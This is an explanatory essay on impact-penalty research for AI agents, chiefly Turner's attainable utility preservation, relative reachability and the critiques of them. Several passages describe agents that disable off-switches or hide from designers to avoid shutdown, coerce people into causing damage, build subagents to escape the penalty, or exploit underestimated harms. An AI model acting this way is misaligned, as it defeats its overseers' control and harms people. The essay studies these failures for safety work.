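Before he proposed AUP, Turner suggested whitelisting, in which designers list the kinds of change an agent may cause and penalise all others. The agent divides the world into objects and estimates what each one is. If it is 90% sure that an object is a vase before pushing it and 10% sure afterwards, 80 percentage points of probability have moved from "vase" to something else. The penalty is proportional to that shift, unless the change is on the list. Designers can build the list from examples, such as videos of acceptable changes.

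An omission from a whitelist is less dangerous than an omission from a list of forbidden acts. If designers forget to permit a harmless change, the agent only misses an opportunity, whereas forgetting to ban a drug leaves the AI in Arbital's example free to use it. But a whitelist's protection depends on how the agent represents the world. An agent that may not break up a floor might come to represent it as a collection of separate tiles, and then remove them without penalty. It could also wipe a hard drive with a magnet, since the drive would still be a hard drive.

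Turner found a deeper problem with penalizing the agent for every forbidden change, whoever causes it. The agent then has a reason to stop other people from breaking vases, as well as to avoid breaking them itself. The easiest way to do this might be to lock everything away where nobody can touch it, which would again interfere with people, on a much larger scale than taking someone's sushi.

The inaction baseline helps only when people would have done the same thing without the agent. Suppose the agent moves a vase and a person then decides to break it. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have stayed intact, so the agent is penalized for the person's decision. This gives the agent a reason to control how people react to its actions.

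Turner tried to separate the agent's effects from those of people's responses by simulating what would happen if the agent did nothing but people responded as though it had acted. Effects that still occur are attributed to the people, and the agent is penalized only for the rest. When earlier actions change what people can do later, the agent has to repeat this comparison at every step. This method assumes that the agent can perfectly predict people's choices and the consequences of its own actions.

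Even then, excusing the agent for changes other people cause creates a loophole. The agent can threaten someone until they break the vase, and the damage counts as theirs. A ban on threats would not be enough, because influence comes in many degrees. A person might start a forest fire, persuade someone else to start one, or carelessly say something that leads to one. Turner could not find a way to distinguish forcing someone to break a vase at gunpoint from doing something after which they choose to break it, without making value judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

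He acknowledged that he had worked on the problem only briefly and might have missed a better solution. He later suggested that any penalty based on the state of the world would face this dilemma. His next measure, AUP, is based instead on what the agent could achieve.

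## Penalties on changes to what can be achieved

Turner came to think that whitelisting had failed because it tried to measure effects on the world. Posting as TurnTrout in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), he argued that people judge how big a deal an event is by how much it changes their ability to get what they want. If someone shuffled stars that nobody will ever reach, the physical change would be enormous, but nobody would have reason to care. Losing your keys or failing an important exam changes very little physically but can feel like a disaster.

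He also asks readers to imagine receiving a $20,000 bonus, and then to imagine receiving it without knowing what anything is made of. He predicts that it would feel equally important both times, which would suggest that people don't judge impact by physical detail.

The examples are convincing about how people feel, but the theory leaves open whose beliefs count. In a comment, John Wentworth pointed out that people can want things that don't exist, such as happy ghosts. An AI that preserved people's beliefs about what they can achieve might deceive them. Turner agreed, and gave the example of someone who will soon realise that they are about to drive off a cliff. Realising this would lower their estimate of their prospects, so an AI that protected the estimate would have a reason to distract them. He described the theory as an account of why things feel impactful, and said what to build was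 a separate question.

### From people's abilities to the agent's

A penalty on changes to what people can achieve seems to require detailed knowledge of human values. One reader raised this objection, and another, Matthew Barnett, replied that small mistakes about values should matter less in a penalty than in a goal that an agent maximises. Turner answered the objection by leaving human values out and measuring what the agent itself could achieve.

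This can work only if different goals depend on the same things. In Turner and colleagues' example of a factory, spilt paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine interferes with every product it could have made. The designers' true goal is probably among those affected. An agent that can still achieve a varied set of other goals can probably still achieve the true one too, even if nobody has written that goal down.

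The substitution leaves a gap because AUP protects the agent's own options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes. A robot that locks a person out of a room may have lost nothing by this measure if it can still enter the room.

### The AUP formula

In AUP, designers choose a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. The attainable value Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in situation s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. It never has to pursue the goal. It only keeps track of how well it could. With ∅ standing for doing nothing, the agent maximises

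R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

R is the task reward. The sum after λ adds the size of the change in each attainable value, whether up or down, that the action causes compared with doing nothing. It is divided by the scale, which is the total attainable value after doing nothing.

Suppose the robot that fetches the box has two auxiliary goals, watering the plants and arranging flowers in the vase. If it breaks the vase, it can still put the flowers in a jug, but that is worth much less. The long route uses some time and battery, which slightly reduces the value it can get from each goal. To keep the arithmetic short, each route counts as one action.

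| Option | Task reward | Attainable value, plants | Attainable value, flowers | Change divided by scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Through the vase | 1.0 | 10 | 2 | 8/20 = 0.4 |
| Around it | 0.8 | 9 | 9 | 2/20 = 0.1 |

The short route scores 1.0 − 0.4λ and the long route scores 0.8 − 0.1λ. The long route is better than the short one when λ is above 2/3, and better than doing nothing when λ is below 8. Between those values, the robot fetches the box without breaking the vase, even though nobody told it that breaking vases is bad.

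This example is easy because one of the auxiliary goals happens to involve the vase. Turner and colleagues instead drew their auxiliary goals at random, giving every possible situation a reward between 0 and 1. They found that a handful of these goals was enough in small worlds, even though a random goal is unlikely to resemble "leave the vase alone". *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reports that a single random goal was enough to avoid many side effects in a much larger world. Designers could also reuse goals that the agent has already learned. An agent trained to handle vases, then to clean, then to operate machinery would be penalised on its next job for anything that affected those three abilities.

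Relative reachability is a special case of AUP that has one auxiliary goal for reaching each possible situation and penalises only losses. AUP doesn't require comparing every pair of situations, but the agent must learn the attainable value of each auxiliary goal. Turner and colleagues proved that a standard trial-and-error method eventually learns these values and the penalised reward when the numbers of situations and actions are finite.

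### What the scale and λ mean

The changes are divided by the scale because the units of a reward function are arbitrary. If designers multiply every auxiliary reward by 100, the changes and the scale both become 100 times larger, so the penalty stays the same.

Dividing by the scale does not protect against adding a constant. If every attainable value in the table were 10 higher, the changes would still be 8 and 2 but the scale would be 40, so both penalties would halve. The robot would then break the vase at any λ below 4/3 instead of 2/3, even though adding a constant doesn't change which outcomes are better under the goal. Turner and colleagues offer an alternative that avoids this by dividing by the penalty for some mild action. Both quantities are then differences, so the constant cancels out.

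The effect of a given λ also depends on the scale of the task reward. If the designers multiply the task reward by 10, they have to multiply λ by 10 to get the same behaviour.

The penalty also discourages the agent from finishing its task when doing so ends the run. The agent can't achieve any auxiliary goal after that, so every attainable value drops to zero and the change equals the whole scale, even if the agent has left the room in perfect order. In most of Turner and colleagues' test worlds, reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the run, so the agent scored 1 − λ for finishing. With λ above 1, it never finished.

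The wide safe range in the vase example, from 2/3 to 8, depends on the example's numbers and on how the task ends. Overman and Bayati write that the method's main limitations include the lack of a principled way to choose λ for a desired level of safety and of any guarantee about how often the agent will do something unwanted.

### Why gains count as well as losses

AUP penalises an agent for becoming more able to do things, as well as less able. Turner and colleagues justify this with the example of a robot that its designers are about to switch off. If the robot does nothing, it will be off and its attainable values will be zero. If it hides somewhere in the factory, it stays on and keeps values of, say, 10 and 10. A penalty on losses alone would be zero for hiding, because hiding only raises the values, but AUP counts a change of 20.

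The same reasoning applies to power in general. Money, computing hardware and control of factories are useful for almost any goal, so an agent that acquires them raises most of its attainable values at once. Spending them on one goal lowers its attainable values for the others. Turner saw these gains and losses as the two basic kinds of impact, and a penalty on losses alone would miss the gains. He later argued that the gains are the ones to worry about in very capable systems, because an agent with a bad goal has to gain power to cause a catastrophe.

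The drawback is that the penalty also applies to harmless gains in ability. For example, a robot that charges its battery or picks up a useful key is penalized because it becomes better at many things. Turner also accepted that the penalty would hold back an AI with good goals, since stopping somebody else's dangerous project may take a lot of power.

The formula as written still penalizes disabling the off-switch too little, because it compares only one action with one moment of inaction. Suppose the robot will be switched off unless it disables the switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step it stays on. With γ at 0.996, disabling the switch now gives an attainable value of 250. Doing nothing now gives 249, because an agent that cared only about staying on would disable the switch at the next step. The measured change is 1 when it should be about 250.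 The longer simulation already described for delayed effects fixes this, because in it a robot that never acts is switched off, so the full difference is measured.

### The theorem on free attainable utility

Turner's first version of AUP, in 2018, used every computable utility function as an auxiliary goal. Each function scored the agent's actions and observations between 0 and 1, and had a weight of 2 to the power −ℓ, where ℓ is the length in bits of the program that computes it. A function whose program is 10 bits longer therefore counts about a thousandth as much. No real computer could run this version, but Turner used it to prove a general result he called "no free attainable utility".

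The theorem states that any action that changes how well the agent could achieve its own goal, compared with doing nothing, must also change how well it could achieve at least one other goal. If the action improves the agent's prospects, the agent must expect a higher chance of seeing something that its own utility function scores highly. Some other utility function also scores that observation highly, so its attainable value rises too. The same argument applies when the action worsens the agent's prospects. Because the penalty gives every computable utility function a positive weight, an action that helps the agent with its goal can never have a penalty of zero.

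The theorem is much weaker than it sounds, because the "other goal" can be the agent's own utility function divided by two. This function is different from the original and computable, and its attainable value changes whenever the original's does, which proves the theorem in one line. So the theorem doesn't show that an action affects any goal that people would consider different, let alone one they care about.

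The result also gives no useful minimum for the penalty, which could be positive but far too small to influence the agent. One reader of Turner's proposal thought the result showed a bias towards inaction, not that AUP measures impact, and that seems right.

The theorem depends on including all computable utility functions, whereas any real system would use a short list. The same reader described an infinite set of goals for which the penalty vanishes. Under each goal, a world's score depends on its intact vases and flowerpots, weighted in some proportion, and is zero if they are all broken beyond repair. If the agent starts in such a world, every attainable value stays at zero whatever it does. Turner agreed that the theorem fails for this set, but he expected many finite sets to work in practice because power helps with most goals. That is a claim about the real world, so it has to be supported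 by experiments.

### The impact unit and the budget

In the 2018 version, Turner measured penalties against a fixed small act instead of dividing by total attainable value. Designers build a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip when the agent sends it a signal. The penalty for sending the signal is the impact unit. Designers then allow the agent a budget of N units, and it maximises

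task utility − total penalty / (N × impact unit).

Task utility lies between 0 and 1, so the agent never takes an action whose penalty exceeds the whole budget. Armstrong and Levinstein's ceiling on task value rules out such actions for the same reason.

In one of Turner's examples, the agent's task is to get paint on the floor. It can knock over a bucket of paint or walk through a one-way door into a closet. The four equally weighted auxiliary goals are to have the floor painted, to have it unpainted, to be in the closet and to be outside it. The impact unit is 0.5 and N is 1. Knocking over the bucket makes one of the four goals unattainable, for a penalty of 0.25. This uses half the budget, so the agent scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Walking into the closet rules out two goals and achieves nothing, for a score of −1, so the agent spills the paint and then stops.

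In his off-switch example, the agent is 95% sure that a person is about to switch it off, and it has three auxiliary goals, one for standing in each of three squares. If it disables the switch, all three values go from 0 to 1 in the cases where it would have been off. The penalty is 0.95, or 1.9 times the budget, so the agent leaves the switch alone however valuable its task is. If it switches itself off, the penalty is 0.05, a tenth of the budget, because in the other 5% of cases it would have stayed on. The penalty therefore gives the agent a reason to accept being switched off but no reason to switch itself off.

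An agent that gains from a larger budget might try to make the paperclip signal more impactful. Turner proposed adding a penalty of 1.01, just enough to outweigh any possible task utility, to every action the agent expects to raise the unit. He also suggested taking the smallest non-zero impact among some 50 similar acts, and the smallest measured so far. One reader objected that about half of all actions might raise the unit very slightly, leaving the agent with little it could do, and Turner called this a great point.

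The agent also has to keep track of how much of its budget it has used. Suppose each press of a button uses a tenth of the budget and has a good chance of finishing the task. An agent that counts only future penalties will press again after every failure, and can go far over its budget if it is unlucky. Turner therefore had past penalties count against any further action until the end of a long period, such as a hundred years. He acknowledged that the penalty captures less and less of an action's long-term effects towards the end of the period, so an agent could gain by waiting.

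Designers would start with a small N and raise it until the agent became useful. This is more orderly than lowering an arbitrary λ, because each step adds the same number of paperclip-sized impacts. But nobody can tell beforehand which plans the next increase will allow, and designers with a moderately useful AI will be tempted to raise N again.

### The properties Turner first required

Shortly before publishing AUP, Turner listed sixteen properties that an impact measure should have to be safe in arbitrarily powerful agents.

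| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Goal-agnostic | The measure works with any task |
| Value-agnostic | It uses no information about what humans care about |
| Representation-agnostic | It gives about the same answer however the agent describes the world |
| Environment-agnostic | It works in any computable environment |
| Natural kind | It rests on one clear and universal concept |
| Apparently rational | It needs no hacks, such as a belief the agent can never revise |
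| Scope-sensitive | Larger impacts cost more |
| Irreversibility-sensitive | Impacts that are harder to undo cost more |
| Corrigible | It never makes the agent harder to correct |
| Shutdown-safe | Plans that would be dangerous if interrupted halfway cost more |
| No offsetting | The agent has no reason to cancel out its own effects artificially |
| No clinginess or scapegoating | The agent has no reason to control other people or to have them do its damage |
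| Knowably low-impact | Designers can know the maximum impact before they switch the agent on |
| Dynamically consistent | The agent has no reason to escape the measure later, for example by building a successor without it |
| Plausibly efficient | A practical approximation seems possible |
| Robust | It catches every high-impact act without a list of ways it might fail |

The second property matters most for choosing between the two proposals. An impact measure is meant as protection in case designers fail to give an AI the right values. If the measure depends on learned values, the same failure could make it ineffective too.

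Turner gave AUP a tick for every property, but explained that a tick could mean anything from "probably true" to "provably true". Some ticks were generous, such as the one for efficiency, since he said he didn't yet know how to make the method practical without losing the other properties.

The list also doesn't require that the agent be able to do anything useful. A reader noted that a flat penalty of 1.01 on every action except doing nothing would satisfy almost all of the list, and an agent with that penalty would never do anything. Turner later added a notice that he no longer endorsed grading impact measures this way. His much shorter replacement requires a measure to be easy to specify, to put catastrophes far out of the agent's reach, and to keep reasonable plans within reach. The last requirement rules out the flat penalty.

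### What problem the penalty solves

In the 2019 argument for AUP, goal-setting is a repeated game between designers and agent, but the game is not defined. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) defined it in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*. The agent starts work knowing only which reward functions the designers might have in mind and how likely each one is. The designers later tell it the true one. Until then, the agent is like a driver without a passenger, who does well to wait somewhere convenient for many possible destinations.

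If the designers have the same probability p of announcing the true reward at every step, the agent does best before the announcement by maximising

average reward + p/(1 − p) × average attainable value.

Both averages run over the possible reward functions, and the agent also discounts the future a little more than usual because the announcement may come at any time. When the designers expect to take about ten steps to correct the agent, p is 0.1 and attainable value gets a weight of 0.11. When they expect to take two, p is 0.5 and the weight is 1. In this game, at least, the weight on keeping options open depends on how soon a correction is likely to come, because the agent should prepare more for an earlier one.

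The solution can be written as a penalty, much like AUP's, for having less attainable value than inaction would have left. But it has no absolute value signs, so the agent benefits from increasing its abilities. This follows from the game's assumption that the agent cannot delay or prevent the announcement. In a real factory, the agent might hide from its designers, and the paper warns that an agent that maximises its own power may do this. The game therefore supports AUP's penalty on losses, but the penalty on gains depends on the separate argument about shutdown.

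*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) avoids having to set weights by ranking the agent's objectives. A penalty like AUP's comes fourth, below objectives such as keeping the off-switch within people's reach, and the task comes fifth. Ranking the penalty above the task would, on its own, stop the box-fetching robot from setting out, since both of its routes have a penalty above zero.

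### Keeping future tasks possible

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* starts from a similar idea, that a broken vase matters because somebody may later want to put flowers in it. Krakovna and her co-authors reward the agent for leaving the world in a state where it could still carry out other tasks. Each future task is to reach one particular state, and all states are equally likely to be chosen. A task that would take the agent n steps is worth γⁿ, and a task it can't complete is worth 0. The extra reward is the average of these values multiplied by a weight, β. AUP's designers have to choose λ, and here the designers pick the highest β at which the agent still completes its current task.

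Used alone, this reward leads to interference. The robot in the sushi restaurant would take the dish from the belt, because a future task might involve it. In the simplest version of the problem, the dish is either uneaten or eaten, and eating it is irreversible. With γ at 0.99, the agent has a reason to stop the customer from eating unless designers make tasks that start from an empty dish at least a hundred times as likely as tasks that need a full one.

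The remedy is a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, which filters the future tasks. The method imagines a reference agent that has followed the baseline policy since the start. When a future task comes up, both agents attempt it, and the real one gets credit only once both have finished. The credit therefore depends on whichever agent is slower. With γ at 0.99, some cases come out like this:

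| Future task | Steps for the agent | Steps for the reference agent | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers in the vase, which the agent went around | 5 | 5 | 0.95 |
| Flowers in the vase, which the agent broke | Impossible | 5 | 0 |
| Serving the sushi, which the agent took from the belt | 5 | Impossible | 0 |
| Watering plants, after the agent moved the can closer | 2 | 5 | 0.95 |

The agent loses credit if it breaks the vase, because the reference agent could still have used the vase. It gains no credit for saving the sushi, because the customer would otherwise have eaten it.

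The paper proves that this removes the incentive to interfere in worlds without chance. It defines such an incentive as existing when, with no current task, some policy would earn more of the extra reward than the baseline policy. The slower agent's time can never be shorter than the reference agent's, so no policy can earn more extra reward than the reference agent would earn by itself, which is exactly what the baseline policy earns. In these worlds, the method gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability, but those incentives follow from an assumption about future tasks, whereas relative reachability starts with a penalty.

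The proof fails when chance is involved, as with the room that a person has a 10% chance of entering. Suppose the person would knock over a vase in that room. If chance plays out separately for the two agents and the real one does nothing, the vase survives for both 81% of the time. If the real agent locks the door, that rises to 90%. The remedy already described is to give both agents the same chance events. This works in a simulation, but according to the paper, it is unclear how anyone could do it in the real world.

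The main difference from AUP, shown in the last row of the table, is that an agent gets neither a reward nor a penalty for becoming more capable than its reference. If the baseline policy leads to the agent being switched off, the reference agent can't complete any future task. The real agent then earns no credit whether it accepts shutdown or escapes it, so the method gives it no reason to leave the off-switch alone.

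## Arguments that an impact penalty can be gamed or needs human values

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that an impact measure could be value-agnostic, as Turner wanted, and still work. He was the reader who had raised the example of a flat penalty on every action, and he suspected a more general problem.

### Shah's three-way conflict

Shah claimed that an impact measure that doesn't depend on human values can't both rule out every catastrophic plan and leave the agent free to do useful work.

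He imagined a world in which people cared enormously about never losing to a machine at the board game Go. Building AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players, would have been a catastrophe there. But AlphaGo had very little physical effect, so an impact measure that ignored human values would probably have allowed it. A penalty strict enough to stop it would also have stopped most useful programs.

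Turner complained that the claim seemed impossible to falsify. He asked for an example of a terrible outcome with a low impact by any value-free standard, and said he had yet to see one. He also warned that it is hard to tell "it can't be done" from "I don't see how to do it", and thought this confusion had already held back work on impact measures. He had spent only two months on AUP at that point.

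Shah agreed that he hadn't proved the claim, or even given an argument that should convince most people. But he thought the argument was good enough that anyone who proposes a measure should explain why it doesn't apply.

The claim's plausibility depends on what counts as a catastrophe. If a catastrophe is anything that some possible set of values would condemn, the claim is almost certainly true, because any useful act is a disaster by some standard. If only outcomes that real people would call catastrophes count, they might share a feature that an impact measure could detect without information about why people object to them. Turner suggested that this feature was an AI gaining a lot of power.

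Turner also thought that AUP would indirectly make an agent pay some attention to human values. The penalty applies to anything that changes the chance that people switch the agent off. If people commit to switching it off only when it misbehaves, the agent has a reason to avoid whatever they would disapprove of. Shah liked this, but replied that AUP becomes less value-agnostic the more its safety depends on approval. He also worried that almost any unfamiliar action might make people slightly more likely to switch the agent off, which would leave it with little it could do. Turner acknowledged that fear of disapproval gives an agent no reason to avoid a harm if it is practically sure nobody will find out.

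### How much a penalty has to know about people

Armstrong's *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient* begins with engineers who announce a low-impact AI with only four outputs. Three of the outputs turn on a green, a red or a blue light. The fourth either starts a nuclear war or turns on a yellow light, and the engineers can't remember which.

Whether an action has a low impact depends on the utility function used to measure it. Suppose a utility function is zero if no yellow light comes on in a particular room during a given hour, and an enormous negative number if one does. By this measure, a war has a low impact and turning on a yellow lamp in that room is a disaster. An AI that had to have a low impact by every possible utility function would have to do almost anything to avoid turning on the lamp.

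The function is absurd, but Armstrong argues that someone has to tell the AI so. Someone also has to tell it which irreversible changes matter, because strictly speaking every change is irreversible, even a disturbance to the air currents in a room. A measure that penalises breaking the vase but not stirring the air depends on a choice about what matters. Designers may make that choice without noticing, by simulating a room that contains a vase but no air.

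AUP partly answers the lamp example, because in Turner's version each auxiliary goal runs from 0 to 1, so no single goal can outweigh the rest by being extreme. Suppose there are 100 equally weighted goals. If the lamp changes one goal by 1 and the war lowers 60 goals by 0.5, the lamp adds 1 to the total change and the war adds 30. But the choice of goals still matters, because the lamp could count for more than the war if most of the goals were about the colour of lamps.

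Choosing the goals at random may not help outside a simulation. Victoria Krakovna, who led the work on relative reachability, expected most random goals in the real world to be about things like the positions of air molecules. An agent that can't see molecules would treat all those positions as the same, as people do. But people can't see some poisonous gases either, so designers may not want to limit an agent to human senses.

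Shah thought Armstrong's argument was too formal. Shah argued that programmers often get decent results on problems that nobody can solve in every case, and that an AI with sensible concepts would probably never take the lamp function seriously. Armstrong replied that this was his point, since people have to at least partly define what makes a utility function reasonable. Shah was willing to rely on informal reasoning for that definition, unless the risk of failure had to be below one in a billion.

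Armstrong thought the necessary knowledge is easier to get than a complete account of human values. People who disagree about politics and morality still agree that a robot shouldn't smash vases needlessly and can ignore air currents. A single definition of low impact could therefore suit many rival utility functions. But he expected finding that definition to be the hardest part of the problem, mainly because his own attempts had failed.

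Krakovna similarly suspected that no measure could be both useful and truly value-agnostic, but she didn't think this mattered much, because a measure only has to be easier to obtain than human values in general. She cited as an example a method by Shah and others that infers what people care about from the state of the world before the robot starts work. If a vase is still intact in a room where people walk every day, they have probably been walking around it. Nobody has to instruct the robot, although it could miss things that have survived by luck.

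She also suggested choosing auxiliary goals that cover a broad sample of what people care about. Overman and Bayati's method would allow this, since it accepts any scoring function in place of AUP's attainable values. Another participant in the discussion proposed asking people how different two outcomes are rather than which is better. People could then teach an AI that a broken vase is a real difference and a draught is not, without ranking every possible world.

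These suggestions give up some of the independence that Turner wanted, because an AI that misunderstands people may also misunderstand what to protect. But such a mistake does less harm in a penalty than in a goal. An AI that wrongly thinks vases matter twice as much as rugs might sacrifice rugs if its goal is to maximise what people value, whereas a penalty with the same error would still discourage damage to both.

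### Butterfly effects

Even a measure that ignored air molecules would have to deal with the larger changes they lead to. Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that any computer doing something important gives off heat, which eventually changes the weather. People also wait for its programs to finish, so they do things at different times, meet different people and have different children. If all of this counts as impact, every action has an enormous impact and the penalty prevents the agent from doing anything.

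People get around this by ignoring effects that they couldn't easily have predicted. In Krakovna's example, we hold someone responsible for walking into a busy street and getting hit by a car, but not for walking past a building just as a brick falls. An AI could follow the same rule, but it might be much better at prediction. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, whether a voter eats apricots for breakfast decides an election. This is harmless only as long as the AI doesn't know about the effect. If it does know, and the impact measure doesn't count such effects, it can decide the election by choosing the voter's breakfast.

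Krakovna thought the easiest fix would be to limit the agent's ability to model the consequences of its actions, which would also make it less useful. Lindner and colleagues reject this fix because an agent needs to predict consequences to avoid side effects. Describing the world in coarser terms doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the weather is already a coarse description and a capable AI might change how it represents the world.

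Measures based on what the agent can achieve may work better. Krakovna noted that even if every action leads to a different future, an agent can still check whether those futures contain usable vases. Suppose a step north and a step south will cause storms in different places, but the agent can't foresee either storm. On average, it expects to be able to achieve as much either way, so the AUP penalty is the same. If it foresees that one storm will wreck a factory it could have used, it expects to be able to achieve less, and the penalty rises.

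A storm that wrecks only things outside the auxiliary goals would still add nothing to the penalty. Filan therefore argued that the list of goals is a description of what matters. If it differs too much from what people care about, the penalty will either block everything or miss real harm. He suspected that getting the list right would take about as much human input as teaching an AI human values, in which case designers could teach it those values and skip the penalty. He called this an impression rather than a belief.

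Filan was more hopeful about looking inside a system to see whether it is deliberately trying to influence something it shouldn't care about, such as who will be born. This would distinguish deliberate influence from accidental side effects. But he thought it might require several philosophical advances, including a better account of what it means for a system to refer to something or to optimise it.

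Wei Dai had a broader doubt. He expected that impact measures might work in toy models but that harmful side effects in the real world would be too complex for any formula to capture. AUP avoids some of this difficulty by trying to prevent only catastrophes. But he argued that an AI relying on AUP would then be unsafe to use for ordinary jobs, such as inventing a better widget, because it might still do a lot of lesser damage.

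### When the penalty is slightly wrong

Abram Demski, who also works on AI alignment, pointed out that a perfect impact penalty would improve a flawed goal, but a slightly wrong one might make it worse. The agent searches for plans that score well on the task and the penalty together, so it favours plans whose impact the measure underestimates. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Plan | Task reward | True impact | Measured impact | Score with λ at 0.2 |
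|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Careless | 1.0 | 3 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Hidden damage | 0.9 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Without a penalty, the agent chooses the careless plan, which has a true impact of 3. Adding the penalty makes it choose the plan with hidden damage instead, which has a true impact of 20. As with the heroin patches, blocking one bad plan can lead the agent to another. Demski thought this was a reason for concern even when nobody could find a specific flaw in a measure.

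Demski preferred to make the agent search less hard. One such method, quantilization, picks a plan at random from those that rank near the top instead of always taking the best. If the agent picks from the top 1,000 plans and only one of them hides serious damage, the chance of choosing it is one in 1,000. An agent like this could still cause a catastrophe through negligence, since nothing makes it try to avoid one. He considered that more manageable than an agent that searches for gaps in its own safeguard.

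### Building a second agent

Armstrong found a gap of this kind in AUP. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, a robot in a small grid world earns its reward by reaching a blue button. The penalty tracks a single auxiliary goal, reaching a red button quickly. Parts for a second robot lie nearby.

Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the first robot assembles the second one without legs, programs it to wait two turns and then pursue the first robot's goal, and finally gives it legs. At every stage, the first robot could still walk to the red button as quickly as before, so its attainable value doesn't change and there is no penalty. After that, the first robot does nothing. Since the baseline compares each action with doing nothing, the penalty stays at zero whatever the second robot does.

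The longer simulations that catch delayed effects don't always help. In them, the agent imagines following a default policy for many steps. The first robot can program the second to preserve the first's attainable value as long as the first follows the default policy, and to act freely once it doesn't. If the default policy ever involves doing something, the first robot can free the second by doing nothing. The trick fails if the default is to do nothing, because the second robot then can't tell the simulation from reality.

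The plain inaction baseline leaves a smaller gap. Suppose the first robot starts 8 steps from the red button, γ is 0.9, and the penalty counts only gains in attainable value. That value starts at 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. The short route to the blue button passes one step from the red one, where the value would be 0.9, so the first robot would incur a penalty of 0.47λ there unless it took a long detour. The second robot can take the short route without a penalty, because the first one is still 8 steps from the red button.

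This works only if the first robot can't order the second one to press the red button, since that ability would raise the first robot's attainable value. The second robot also can't plan to press the button itself. The penalty therefore still restricts what the second robot does, but no longer restricts its power.

A penalty on losses is harder to escape, because if the first robot gives away its only legs, it can no longer reach the red button unless the second robot obeys its orders. Armstrong concluded that the loophole undermines AUP, which is meant to limit an agent's power, more than relative reachability, which is meant to keep situations reachable.

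Banning second agents wouldn't solve the problem, partly because a rolling boulder could do the same job. More generally, an agent can avoid the penalty by restricting its own future actions. If the robot could make itself unable to turn while walking, it could pass beside the red button without ever being able to reach it.

These are toy examples with one auxiliary goal, and a long list of goals would impose many more constraints on the second agent. Armstrong acknowledged this but replied that a more intelligent agent would also have many more ways to satisfy those constraints. It would only need to reduce the penalty, not remove it.

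Turner proposed one repair in 2018, before Armstrong worked out these examples. It adds a penalty of 1.01 to any action that doesn't improve the agent's prospects for its main goal compared with doing nothing. Actions whose only purpose is to avoid the impact penalty should therefore incur this added penalty. A commenter objected that a second agent could also help slightly with the task, which would avoid the added penalty. Turner left the details open.

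In 2020 he suggested replacing the auxiliary goals with the agent's own goal. An agent seeks power to achieve that goal, he reasoned, so it can't benefit from power without becoming measurably better able to achieve it. His final version of the penalty was

λ × max(V(after acting) − V(after doing nothing), 0) / (best total now − total if it does nothing first).

V is the reward the agent could collect from the next step onwards, and the totals also include the reward from the current step. Suppose the best total is 100, and doing nothing for the first step reduces it to 99. If the agent collects 1 point now and can still collect 99 later, the penalty is zero. If it spends the step on better equipment, earning nothing now but making 100 available later, the penalty is λ. The agent can take rewards within reach without penalty, but it is penalized for becoming more able to collect rewards later.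 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, noted that this is safe only if grabbing immediate rewards is safe.

Armstrong described a way around this version too, which a reader named Ofer had pointed out first. Suppose the second robot could be ready on turn 10. The first robot programs it to stay idle for one turn if it is ready on turn 10, but to start immediately if it is ready on turn 11. Either way, it starts work on turn 12. Pausing for a turn makes no difference to the first robot's prospects, so continuing to build incurs no penalty.

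Turner accepted that this problem remained after all his other improvements, which suggested it was harder to solve. He still expected a solution, because earlier objections that seemed fatal had turned out fixable. That record is only weak evidence here, since Armstrong's objection applies to any penalty defined by what the agent itself could do in future, however designers calculate it.

### Whose power the penalty protects

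Shah had a different doubt about basing the penalty on the agent's own goal. That goal differs from people's goals, or no penalty would be needed, so it is unclear why limiting the agent's ability to achieve it should preserve people's ability to achieve theirs.

Turner answered that both depend on how much power the agent has. Shah agreed that keeping an agent's power low would probably work, but he didn't believe this penalty would keep it low unless it was strong enough to stop the agent from doing anything. He also didn't see how an agent could pursue a goal over time without becoming more able to achieve it, since most plans begin with steps that make later ones easier.

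Turner compared the idea to telling a factory manager to make a lot of paperclips this month without increasing production capacity or upgrading the machines. Shah asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, make people work longer hours, or switch to a supplier whose steel causes fewer defects. Shah didn't know which of these would count as increasing capacity. Turner thought there was a clear difference between making 10 paperclips a day and making 10 a day after taking over the planet. That seems right, but a formula also has to handle the ordinary cases in between, and Turner left Shah's questions for later.

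Designers could instead protect people's power directly. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) describes earlier work that had agents increase a person's "empowerment", a measure of how much someone's actions can influence the state of the world. The paper proposes a similar objective that combines the power of many individuals. A robot that locked someone out of a room would then be reducing the power it was supposed to preserve. The designers wouldn't have to say what people want, but they would need a model of how people behave, including what people know about the AI and expect of one another.

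### What a trained system learns to pursue

The objections so far assume that an agent pursues the formula its designers give it. Hubinger questioned this in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*. Designers normally add an impact penalty to the loss, the score that training is meant to reduce. If the trained system ends up with some other goal, changing the loss may not help much. The change might make a safer system easier to find through training, but Hubinger thought it would be hard to know whether it had.

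A perfect reward function has the same weakness. Suppose an agent earns its reward by reaching a goal, and the goal is always the only red object in sight. Training gives the same reward to an agent that wants to reach the goal and to one that wants to reach red things. The agent that wants red things will go wrong as soon as it meets another red object, even though its reward function was correct.

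Turner had come to similar doubts about his own work. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he said that AUP doesn't address this problem and that maximising an objective seemed the wrong way to think about alignment. In a 2022 essay, he argued that reward is not, in general, what trained agents try to obtain. When a robot earns a reward for putting away trash, training strengthens whatever computations led it to do so, and these are probably about trash rather than reward. He advised researchers to stop looking for objectives that are safe to maximise, and added notices to his earlier posts on impact measures saying that the posts rested on a misconception.

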